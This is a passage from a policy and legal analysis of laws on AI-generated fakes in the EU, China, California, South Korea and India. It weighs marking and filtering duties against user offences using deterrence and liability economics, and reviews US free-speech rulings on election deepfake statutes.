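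When officials at PUB, the water agency, received the crocodile picture, they did not know which company's system had made it, so they could not have known whose detector to try. The code also addresses this problem, requiring signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Bontcheva and colleagues allow several ways to do this, including a public signpost in the file that identifies the right detector, or a detector that many companies share. Some companies have already begun to converge. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners on transparency tools, which include its SynthID watermark.

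The code is less strict about the quality of markings. Signatories have to test whether their markings survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attempts to remove them. But the code calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure (Bontcheva et al.). Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, so a regulator who thinks a watermark is too fragile will have little to measure it against.

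The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods work, and the Commission expects it to compare them with the code point by point. Even if a company signs, national authorities can still investigate what it does, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026).

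### China's labels and checks

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. They place duties on almost everyone who handles content between the model and the reader.

Providers must add an implicit label to the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-made, gives the provider's name or code, and includes a reference number for the item. The government encourages watermarks but does not require them. Where a service could confuse or mislead the public, as voice cloning and face swapping can, the provider must also add an explicit label, which can be words or a symbol on an image, a notice at the start of a video, or a spoken message or rhythmic signal in a sound file. The explicit label must stay on the file when the user downloads it.

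Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload and respond according to what they find:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares the content AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but there are visible labels or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

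App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. People who publish AI-generated content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply others with tools for doing so. The Measures set no penalties of their own and refer regulators to existing laws.

The duty to declare is a hybrid. It binds users, as a criminal offence does, but it concerns the content's origin rather than its truth. A user can therefore break the rule by posting an undeclared AI-made landscape without meaning to deceive anyone, or comply with it by declaring a fake posted to mislead people.

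In China, a user can ask for a copy without the visible label, and the provider may supply one after making clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which could help the police find someone who then passes the picture off as real. The European Commission, by contrast, reads the EU marking duty as covering how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for marking purposes. China's system therefore helps prosecutors more but gives users less anonymity. The police can learn from an EU marking that a picture is AI-made, but they have to find the sender by other means.

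### California, South Korea and India

California's AI Transparency Act applies only to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The legislature passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's requirements. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that contains the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. These duties don't cover text, so a fake news article written by a chatbot needs no marking.

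The amendment extends the law to other companies in stages. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for provenance data and let users see it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers record provenance data in the pictures they take, which helps people prove that a photo is genuine.

There is no equivalent federal law. Members of Congress introduced an AI Labeling Act in 2026, but it is still a proposal.

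South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a product uses it, and must indicate that the output is AI-made. For ordinary output, a machine-readable marking is enough if the company also tells the user. Realistic fake sound, images or video must carry a notice that people can recognise for themselves. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large AI company, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. By contrast, a person who campaigns with a deepfake faces up to seven years in prison under South Korea's election law.

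An amendment to India's rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, covers realistic sound and pictures made or altered by AI. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if it is. The rules contain no fines, but a service that ignores them risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post. Losing immunity is a serious threat to a social network but may matter less to the maker of an image generator, which might not have had it to begin with.

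| Law | Applies from | Hidden marking | Visible label | Public detection tool | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | Provider | Deployer, for deepfakes and some text | Required | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Provider | Provider, platform and user | Not required | Set by other laws |
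| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large provider | Provider must offer it as an option | Required | $5,000 per violation per day |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Alternative to a visible label for ordinary output | Company offering the service | Not required | 30 million won |
| India, intermediary rules | 20 February 2026 | Provider, where feasible | Provider and large social media services | Not required | Loss of immunity |

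### Duties to filter

Laws that require filtering differ most in what they expect a system to refuse.

Minnesota's 2026 ban on nude-image tools prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic nude, whether or not the user shares the result. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue. Minnesota already punished people who spread intimate deepfakes, but that offence did not help a group of women whose acquaintance had run their photos through such a site and had apparently shared the results with nobody. Those women campaigned for the ban.

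A similar EU prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. It bans systems intended to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans general-purpose systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and classifying outputs. A general image generator that occasionally fails despite good safeguards is therefore lawful in the EU. Minnesota's ban is stricter on the provider of such a generator, because its wording concerns what the provider allows users to do, not how hard the provider tried to prevent it.

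Both laws cover images that are harmful regardless of who sees them or how they are captioned. India's rules go further by requiring services that let people create synthetic material to use reasonable technical measures to prevent output that falsely depicts a person or event in a way likely to deceive. This may be workable for a clone of a politician's voice, but not in the crocodile case, because the landscaper told his lie outside the app.

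China's filtering duty is the broadest. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid output that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image, along with "false and harmful" information. The provider is legally responsible as a content producer. A provider that finds unlawful output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also make output more accurate and reliable, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty about hallucination.

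In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical targets for these duties. A provider should have at least 500 test questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The provider should also have 500 questions that the model ought to answer, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of them. The limit on wrong refusals is a good idea because it lets regulators measure over-blocking, and the other filtering laws discussed here have no similar limit. But the Chinese government decides which topics are forbidden, so the limit protects only speech that the government already accepts.

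### Who counts as the provider

Many AI products have several makers. For example, company A trains an image model and publishes its files for anyone to download. Company B builds a phone app on the model. Developer C removes the watermarking code from another copy and puts the result online.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems, not models. A company that publishes only a model has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages it to build in a watermark. If the company also offers a usable image generator, it becomes a provider subject to that duty, even if it releases the generator under an open-source licence.

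Company B is a provider because it offers the app under its own name. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, B may rely on A's watermark and test results but remains responsible if the marking doesn't work. B may be a start-up with few staff, while A has the expertise.

If C modifies a complete system and offers it under C's own name, C becomes the provider of a new system and has to mark its output. If C uploads only modified model files, C has supplied a component, and the duty to mark does not arise until someone else builds a system from it. A hobbyist who runs the model at home and posts the pictures for fun has no duty to label them. In theory the hobbyist might count as the provider of a home-made system, but no regulator is likely to find out.

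The code does little to close this gap. Commercial signatories must prohibit users from tampering with metadata markings. For open-source releases, mentioning good practice in the documentation is enough.

California tries to deal with C through contracts. A covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the hidden disclosures working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them. This suits a paying business customer but is of little use against an anonymous developer who already has the files, and many open licences can't be revoked. The 2025 amendment is more promising. From January 2027, it bars websites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems that omit the disclosures. There are far fewer such sites than developers, though a site outside California's jurisdiction can ignore the rule.

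China's interim measures apply to those who offer generative AI services to the public, including through a programming interface, so B is a provider and A is not unless it also runs a service. The ban on supplying tools for removing labels might apply to C, if a regulator could show malice. In South Korea, both developers and companies that build on their models count as AI businesses, but the notice duties apply to the service that people use. India's rules also apply to services, so they don't cover A and probably don't cover C.

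All five laws rely on the company that runs the service. This makes sense because the company is usually identifiable and can change its system quickly. But almost none of the provider duties described here apply to a person who runs a model with its safeguards removed on their own computer.

### The case for provider duties

The European Commission presents the marking duty as a way to let people make informed decisions about what they see, at a time when AI allows deception and manipulation at scale. It also lists freedom of expression among the things the duty protects. The duty does not require anyone to remove content or any official to rule on what is true.

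Defenders can also argue that marking helps where the criminal law has gaps. A marking is in the file even if the person who passes it on is innocent, anonymous or abroad, and reading it requires no investigation. The Commission says regulators, independent researchers, civil society organisations, news media and platforms also benefit. A platform that can read markings automatically can label a fake on the day it appears.

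This argument is strong for casual fakes made with popular apps, such as the Pandan picture, but much weaker for an organised campaign, whose members can choose a model that doesn't mark its output. It also depends on the markings surviving and on somebody checking them, and a statute can guarantee neither.

Filtering needs a different defence, because a filter prevents expression. The European Union argues that its prohibition is a justified interference because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows depictions made with consent, and requires only reasonable measures from providers of general systems. The argument holds up well for intimate images, because a provider can usually recognise the harm from the request and the picture. It is harder to apply to false information, where the harm is often not visible in either.

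## What deterrence and liability theory predict

A jail term or a duty to mark AI-generated content changes behaviour only if people and companies expect to lose more than they gain by ignoring it. Economists have modelled that choice since the 1960s, and although the main models predate generative AI, they make fairly definite predictions about both kinds of law.

### What a fake costs the person who posts it

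The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of spending the same time and money on something else. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, Y is what the offender gains, and U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. Under this formula, someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk refrains from the offense when the expected punishment, p × f, exceeds the gain.

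Suppose a conviction for posting a fake video costs the poster the equivalent of $10,000. If courts convict one poster in 1,000, the expected cost is $10, so the law does not deter someone who earns $20 from the video. If courts convict one in 100, the expected cost is $100, which exceeds those earnings.

A government could also reach $100 by leaving the conviction rate at one in 1,000 and raising the penalty to $100,000. A heavier sentence needs no extra detectives, and Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries punished severely but caught few offenders. However, people with judicial experience commonly say that certainty deters more than severity, which in Becker's model means that offenders enjoy risk. If they do, a small chance of a huge penalty is a poor deterrent. Prison also costs the public money, whereas a fine mostly transfers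 money. South Korea's seven-year maximum for campaign deepfakes therefore may not deter more than Minnesota's 90 days, since much depends on how often each place convicts offenders.

In practice, deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. The landscaper at Pandan Reservoir was very easy to trace, yet he told the court he had not expected so much trouble. Anonymous posters may judge their chances of being caught more accurately, and the model predicts that a user offence will do little to deter them.

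This arithmetic leaves out norms and reputation. If people weighed only expected penalties, nearly everyone who could earn $20 from a fake would post one, but most people don't. Some would be ashamed, and others would worry about their jobs or friends. Becker's model has a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, which education might reduce. But the model does not cover where that willingness comes from or whether a new offence changes it.

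The omission probably matters most for amateurs. News of a five-week sentence for a crocodile picture might persuade other pranksters that such a picture is a crime rather than a joke, which would deter them more than their estimate of the risk of punishment. Someone paid to run fifty false accounts has no reputation attached to any of them and presumably has no moral objection to the work.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

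A provider duty applies before anyone makes or sends a fake, and a user offence applies only afterwards. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) examines a similar choice for accidents, namely when the state should set safety rules in advance and when it should instead make people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's answer depends on who knows the risk, who can pay, who escapes being sued, and what each system costs to run. The comparison is imperfect because Shavell was writing about civil damages, and several user offences require no harm.

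Liability works well when the person acting understands the danger better than the state does. For deliberate lies, that person is the user. For simple requests, *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a short causal chain in which the user asks, the model produces text and the user decides whether to send it. According to *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), courts have mostly held users responsible because users can foresee the harm and step in.

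When a model hallucinates, the user knows less than the provider, which has at least some idea how often its model is wrong. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a comparable division of liability for copyright, in which the provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and the user is protected whenever the model might be to blame. The same logic would hold users liable for false statements they request and providers liable for those nobody requested.

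Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $10,000 to lose has no financial reason to treat causing $1 million in harm as worse than causing $10,000. Few individuals could pay for a reservoir closure, but a large AI company could. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), lists several remedies, including criminal punishment and liability for another party with some control over the person who caused the harm.

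Recent proposals for AI disagree about how far to use that second remedy. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, found that blame can shift from an AI system to its user, which leaves victims without full compensation when the user cannot pay. If both the user and the company deploying the AI were careless, it recommends *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield AI developers that join a private oversight scheme from civil claims over users' misuse, though statutory duties such as marking would remain.

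The shield is hard to reconcile with Shavell's reasoning unless the scheme sets demanding standards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a party that could reduce harm but faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it.

Shavell's 2005 survey shows that if courts reach only some wrongdoers, damages must rise to the harm divided by the probability of paying. For a fake that does $5,000 of harm and has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to liability, that is $5 million, which again raises the problem of people who cannot pay. There may also be no victim with reason to sue, since a false story can mislead a million people slightly without giving any of them a claim worth pursuing. Providers of popular apps cannot easily hide, but developers who strip the watermark from an open-weight model can.

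**Administrative costs.** This condition does not clearly favour either approach. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that authorities check compliance with a regulation whether or not anyone has come to harm, but apply liability only after something has gone wrong. This favours user offences. However, provider obligations can be easier to enforce because one test of a watermark covers every image a generator produces, while police have to investigate fakes one at a time.

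Shavell's conditions therefore favour user offences where users knowingly lie and the police can find them, and provider duties where users cannot tell that the information is false, cannot pay for the harm or cannot be found. They also support using both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a regulator cannot see how dangerous each person is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Less dangerous people then take too much care and more dangerous people too little. The EU's marking duty also sets one standard, which applies equally to a Christmas card and a fake confession. Adding liability gives more dangerous people a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lighter standard for everyone.

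The result depends on two assumptions. First, liability must give people some reason to take care, which it does not if they almost never face a claim or have nothing to lose. Second, everyone must meet the standard before they may act. Neither assumption holds for a determined deceiver running an unmarked model at home, so the case for combining the two approaches is strongest for ordinary users of ordinary apps.

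### When a weak duty falls on the wrong company

When several companies make an AI product, the choice of which one to regulate can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for sale. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety, and each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount added.

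As an invented example of the simplest version, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, so the product reaches a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, the model's maker can contribute no safety itself, because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway. The maker's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than it would be with no rule. A minimum of 1.2 would have raised safety. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable minimums for both companies could improve safety and leave both better off.

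The EU's marking duty has a similar structure, because it exempts companies that publish only a model. If the standard is weak, a developer that would have built a watermark into its model might leave the marking to its customers. This may not happen often, because customers can refuse to buy an unmarked model, whereas the companies in Laufer and colleagues' game bargain only over how to share revenue. The game also includes no liars, so it is relevant to how well companies will mark content but not to how deceivers will respond.

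### Are AI providers good gatekeepers?

A *gatekeeper* is someone who does not commit a wrong but can prevent it by withholding cooperation. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such people liable, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. In a talk on financial intermediaries, Boatright (2007) summarised Kraakman's conditions for liability: punishing wrongdoers directly does not work, the market gives gatekeepers too little incentive to prevent wrongdoing, and legal rules can induce them to deter it reliably and at low cost.

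Providers meet the condition about direct punishment only when the police cannot reach the maker of a fake, which excludes cases like Pandan. The condition about the market is easier to meet because many customers want pictures and text that show no sign of AI, so a provider that adds visible labels risks losing them to one that doesn't. A hidden watermark annoys customers less, but it still costs money and mostly benefits other people.

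AI providers are less reliable gatekeepers than auditors. Where the law requires an auditor's signature, a company cannot sell shares to the public without one, but a deceiver does not need any particular AI company's consent. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) concludes that many possible duties on the original developer would be impractical for open models, and that even developers of closed models could not manage every risky modification by others. Providers can therefore act as gatekeepers mainly for casual fakes made with popular apps.

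A duty to mark output costs providers little per file once the system exists, while a duty to filter can lead them to refuse many lawful requests. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a lighter kind of gatekeeping proposed by Gadinis and Mangels. Modelled on money-laundering rules, it would have gatekeepers report suspicious clients to a regulator but not require them to stop those clients. AI providers could do the same with suspicious requests, and China already requires them to report unlawful output. Providers would refuse fewer people, but some people would stop making lawful requests if an official might read them.

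### How many fakes would carry a label?

A label can help a reader only if several things happen in succession. The deceiver has to use a tool that marks its output, the mark has to survive editing and sharing, and the platform has to read it and show a label. Suppose deceivers make 70% of their fakes with marking tools, 60% of the marks survive, and half of platforms display them, each carrying an equal share of the fakes. Then

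0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

so 21% of fakes reach readers with a label. If deceivers respond by moving to unmarked tools and the first factor falls to 0.3, the result is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%.

Better engineering would only partly make up for this. With the first factor at 0.3, raising the survival rate from 60% to 90% brings the result to 13.5%. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which is optimistic because the people most willing to remove a mark are also likely to post where nobody checks for one.

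The calculation is more favourable for someone who already has doubts. An official with a working detection tool does not need a platform, so only the first two factors apply, giving 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. This case fits Pandan better because the picture was sent by phone message.

Evading a marking duty by switching to an unmarked generator takes effort. If finding and running one takes $30 worth of a casual poster's time, a fake clip worth $20 to them is no longer worth making. In Becker's terms, the duty reduces the gain from the offence, so it can deter people even if no one is caught. This works against people with little at stake, but a fraudster expecting $50,000 will still switch.

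### Why creators hide AI use and platforms let them

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled a platform that asks creators to declare AI-made content. In the model, audiences value content less once they know AI made it, the platform detects only some undeclared AI content, and creators who are caught lose trust and face a penalty.

A clip might earn its creator $100 without an AI label and $60 with one. Wu and colleagues assume in their charts that the platform detects 60% of undeclared AI content and that a detected clip earns a fifth less than one its creator labelled, or $48 here. Concealing the AI use then earns 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $48 = $68.80 on average, so the creator hides it. A $15 penalty on detection reduces this average to $59.80, slightly less than the creator would earn by labelling the clip.

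For a deceiver, by contrast, a label may make the fake worthless. Disclosure then earns nothing, while concealment earns $40 on average before any penalty, so the penalty must exceed about $67 to make concealment unprofitable. A penalty that persuades ordinary creators to declare AI use can therefore fail to deter deceivers, and most declared content will be material that was never meant to mislead.

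Wu and colleagues also asked what penalty a profit-seeking platform would choose. In their model, the platform sets a high penalty while AI content is not very valuable, a moderate one as its value rises, and none once it is valuable enough, because enforcement would reduce revenue. Better detection can also lower the platform's profit. These results strengthen the case for legal duties on platforms like those in China and California, since voluntary labelling may decline as AI content improves. But the model includes only revenue and costs, so it cannot show whether the labels would be worth their cost to the public.

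### What a filter refuses

When few requests are deceptive, a filter can refuse more legitimate requests than deceptive ones. If an image service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are deceptive, a filter that stops 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest will block 900 deceptive requests and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
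| Deceptive | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

About 92% of refusals fall on lawful requests, although the filter wrongly refuses only 1% of those requests. To bring that share down to 50%, the filter would have to refuse fewer than one lawful request in 1,100. If it wrongly refused 5% of lawful requests, the maximum that China's standard allows in its tests, they would make up 98% of refusals.

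The filter refuses about eleven lawful requests for each deceptive one it stops, but it could still be worthwhile if the fakes are dangerous and a refused user can simply rephrase. A much larger share of its refusals would be correct in a narrow category where deception is common. If a fifth of the requests to clone a named politician's voice were deceptive, 96% of the same filter's refusals would be correct. Bans on nude-image tools work on this principle, whereas a general filter for "false information" has to screen every kind of request.

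### Why companies block too much

The table leaves out the provider's own interest, which can lead to collateral censorship. Suppose a request earns the provider 2 cents and each deceptive output exposes it to $10 of expected liability. The provider would then make more money by refusing any request with more than a one in 500 chance of being deceptive, including many that are 99% likely to be lawful. It does not bear the user's loss from a refusal. If it also had to count a loss of $1 for each lawful user it turned away, it would refuse only when the chance of deception exceeded about 9%.

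Shavell's survey gives the general rule that liability above the actual harm leads to excessive precautions and too little useful activity. Liability for speech can have this effect even when damages are set correctly, because the provider pays for harmful speech and earns little from valuable speech.

Competition discourages providers from refusing too much, since people leave services that refuse ordinary requests. But it protects common uses better than unpopular ones. A provider loses little business by refusing all political satire, and a rival gains little by allowing it.

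Marking duties create much less of this pressure, because a provider can comply without refusing any requests. If anything, they may lead providers to mark too much. For example, a company that fears a fine might label a lightly edited photograph as AI-made.

### Why honest speakers keep quiet

Becker's test also applies to innocent people if courts sometimes convict them by mistake. A satirist might get $2 worth of pleasure from posting a spoof. If her chance of wrongful conviction is one in 2,000, half the liar's chance, and the penalty is the same $10,000, her expected cost is $5, so she does not post. The liar, who gains $20 from a clip and faces an expected cost of $10, still posts. The law therefore deters only the satirist.

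The example is stylised, but the asymmetry is common because many lawful speakers gain little personally from any one post, while people who deceive for money can gain a lot. Lawful speakers can be deterred even without wrongful convictions. Becker noted that the formula could include arrests, detentions and trials that end without a conviction, and a police interview may be enough to deter an amateur cartoonist.

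A Heritage Foundation paper on securities fraud likewise concludes that severe criminal penalties, vague legal boundaries and easy proof lead honest people to distort companies' public statements to avoid breaking the law. Legislators therefore have a reason to keep requirements such as intent to harm, which lower an honest speaker's risk, and to spend on accurate enforcement before raising sentences. The conclusion is also an argument against Singapore's false-message offence, which does not require intent to harm.

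Norms also complicate this prediction, because some people speak when they think they ought to, whatever penalty they expect, and others stay silent at the first sign of disapproval.

Clear rules set in advance can reduce the fear of legal error. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) modelled firms that face unpredictable courts and found that it can be worth setting safety standards and reducing or removing liability for firms that comply. This helps when an activity is worth more to society than to the person doing it, as is true of a good deal of speech. The EU's code of practice on marking offers providers something close to this safe harbour. A similar one for users is much harder to write, because a provider can check whether a file contains a watermark, but a satirist cannot check in advance whether a court will think she meant to deceive.

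## What courts have decided about free expression

A satirist who cannot predict whether a court will find that she meant to deceive can ask a court to strike down the law. Satirists, legislators and companies have brought many such cases since 2024, mostly in the United States. The results depend largely on which test the court applies, and American judges use a stricter test than European and international bodies do.

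### The American test for lies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. A federal law made this lie a crime whether or not anybody relied on it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law by six votes to three.

The six justices gave two sets of reasons. Four of them, led by Anthony Kennedy, wrote that a statement does not lose the protection of the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, merely because it is false. They suggested that the government publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could check a claim. Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, used a more lenient test but pointed out that older laws against lying are narrower. For example, laws against fraud require some harm, and laws against false reports of crimes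 or catastrophes generally require that serious public harm was foreseeable.

Breyer's reasoning would probably allow an American state to punish the landscaper at Pandan Reservoir if a prosecutor showed that he should have foreseen the closure. Singapore's false-message offence would probably fail under either opinion because it requires only that the sender knew the message was false.

American courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. A few old categories of speech, such as defamation and fraud, get much less protection, so states that want to punish lies try to fit their laws into one of them.

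American courts also treat forced speech, including mandatory labels, as a restriction on speech, and they apply strict scrutiny to most laws that require it. The main exception, from a case about a lawyer's advertisements, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Rules that make political campaigns reveal their donors face an intermediate test. A label that counts as product information therefore has a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but a label that a state requires in a political video has very little chance.

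### Legality, aim and necessity

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights both allow governments to restrict expression on three conditions. The restriction must be based on a law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. It must pursue one of the aims the treaty lists, such as public order, public health or the rights of others. It must also be necessary, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

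These conditions resemble strict scrutiny but give courts more room to weigh competing interests. A court can accept that a state may punish a certain lie and still find five years in prison excessive. The European Court of Human Rights also allows national authorities some latitude, called the *margin of appreciation*. Neither treaty binds Singapore, and China has signed the UN covenant without ratifying it.

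In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court considered fabricated content made without AI. During the 1999 presidential election, the lawyer Sergey Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the president had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year sentence. The European Court found a violation of article 10, partly because the Ukrainian courts had not shown that he knew the report was false and because he had reached so few people. It added that article 10 does not prohibit people from passing on information that they strongly suspect is untrue.

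This reasoning would protect many people who carelessly share false information, and it would cast doubt on any offence that punishes people who merely had "reason to believe" something was false. It offers much less protection to the person who made the forgery.

### California's law on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839, aimed at the people who post them, and AB 2655, aimed at platforms. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

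AB 2839 was a civil law, so it threatened people with lawsuits instead of prison. It covered realistic fake audio, images or video that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. The government or anyone who received the material could sue, even if the defendant had only republished it. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025.

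California's lawyers pointed to the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. Their expert testified that deepfakes can lead people to abstain, and that such material stays in people's memory and spreads too quickly for governments to counteract. The state added that AB 2839 applied only to content that passed for an authentic record, which would exclude obvious jokes. It also compared the law to fraud and defamation laws.

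Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but rejected the comparison with older laws against defamation and fraud. Those laws require actual harm, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. AB 2839 also treated viewpoints differently, since it prohibited fakes that damaged a candidate but allowed those that flattered her.

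The law failed mainly because Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. He listed several:

- using existing law on privacy, copyright and defamation;
- punishing only lies that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters;
- punishing only checkable lies about when, where and how to vote;
- letting only candidates who had suffered harm sue;
- relying on fact-checking and public education.

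Some of these alternatives are weaker than they look. A defamation case can last past the election, and defamation law would not cover a cloned singer who appears to endorse a candidate. But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and Mendez found that California had offered no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they work. The challengers' expert had given evidence that X's crowd-sourced Community Notes and its chatbot Grok could check claims at scale, and the judge accepted this as enough to require the state to prove its case.

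**Labels on parody.** AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a notice that someone had manipulated it for purposes of satire or parody. California argued that this was a disclosure rule like those for campaign donations and should face the more lenient test. Judge Mendez disagreed because comedians work in a creative setting where any compelled sentence changes the work, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The notice also had to be so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many videos.

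California then asked Mendez to strike out only the label's size requirement. He refused, because the remaining rule would have made satirists label their work while more harmful fakes went unlabelled. That objection applies only because the ban on other fakes had already been struck down. A legislature could avoid it by requiring a modest label on every realistic election fake, though Mendez would still have applied strict scrutiny to the label.

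Mendez also held that the law was vague because nobody could reliably predict what "harms" a candidate. A fake video of a politician calling for open borders might please one group of voters and repel another. The state had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. But when Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the video, she took no position, so a satirist could hardly be expected to know.

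The order protects only Kohls and the other named plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the briefs in that appeal concern AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 appears to stand without review. The institute's list of filings ends with a March 2026 brief and includes no Ninth Circuit decision.

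### Other American election laws

Two more federal judges have since ruled against similar laws. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

A 2025 Montana statute restricts deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent mailers with photographs altered to show three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. The candidates complained, and the state's election regulator opened an investigation before the dispute reached court.

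The day before the court hearing in August 2026, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The judge still ruled on the case. She held that protecting elections was a compelling interest but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it, and she granted a preliminary injunction, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. By then, Bartel had spent nearly four months under threat of a penalty for the mailers.

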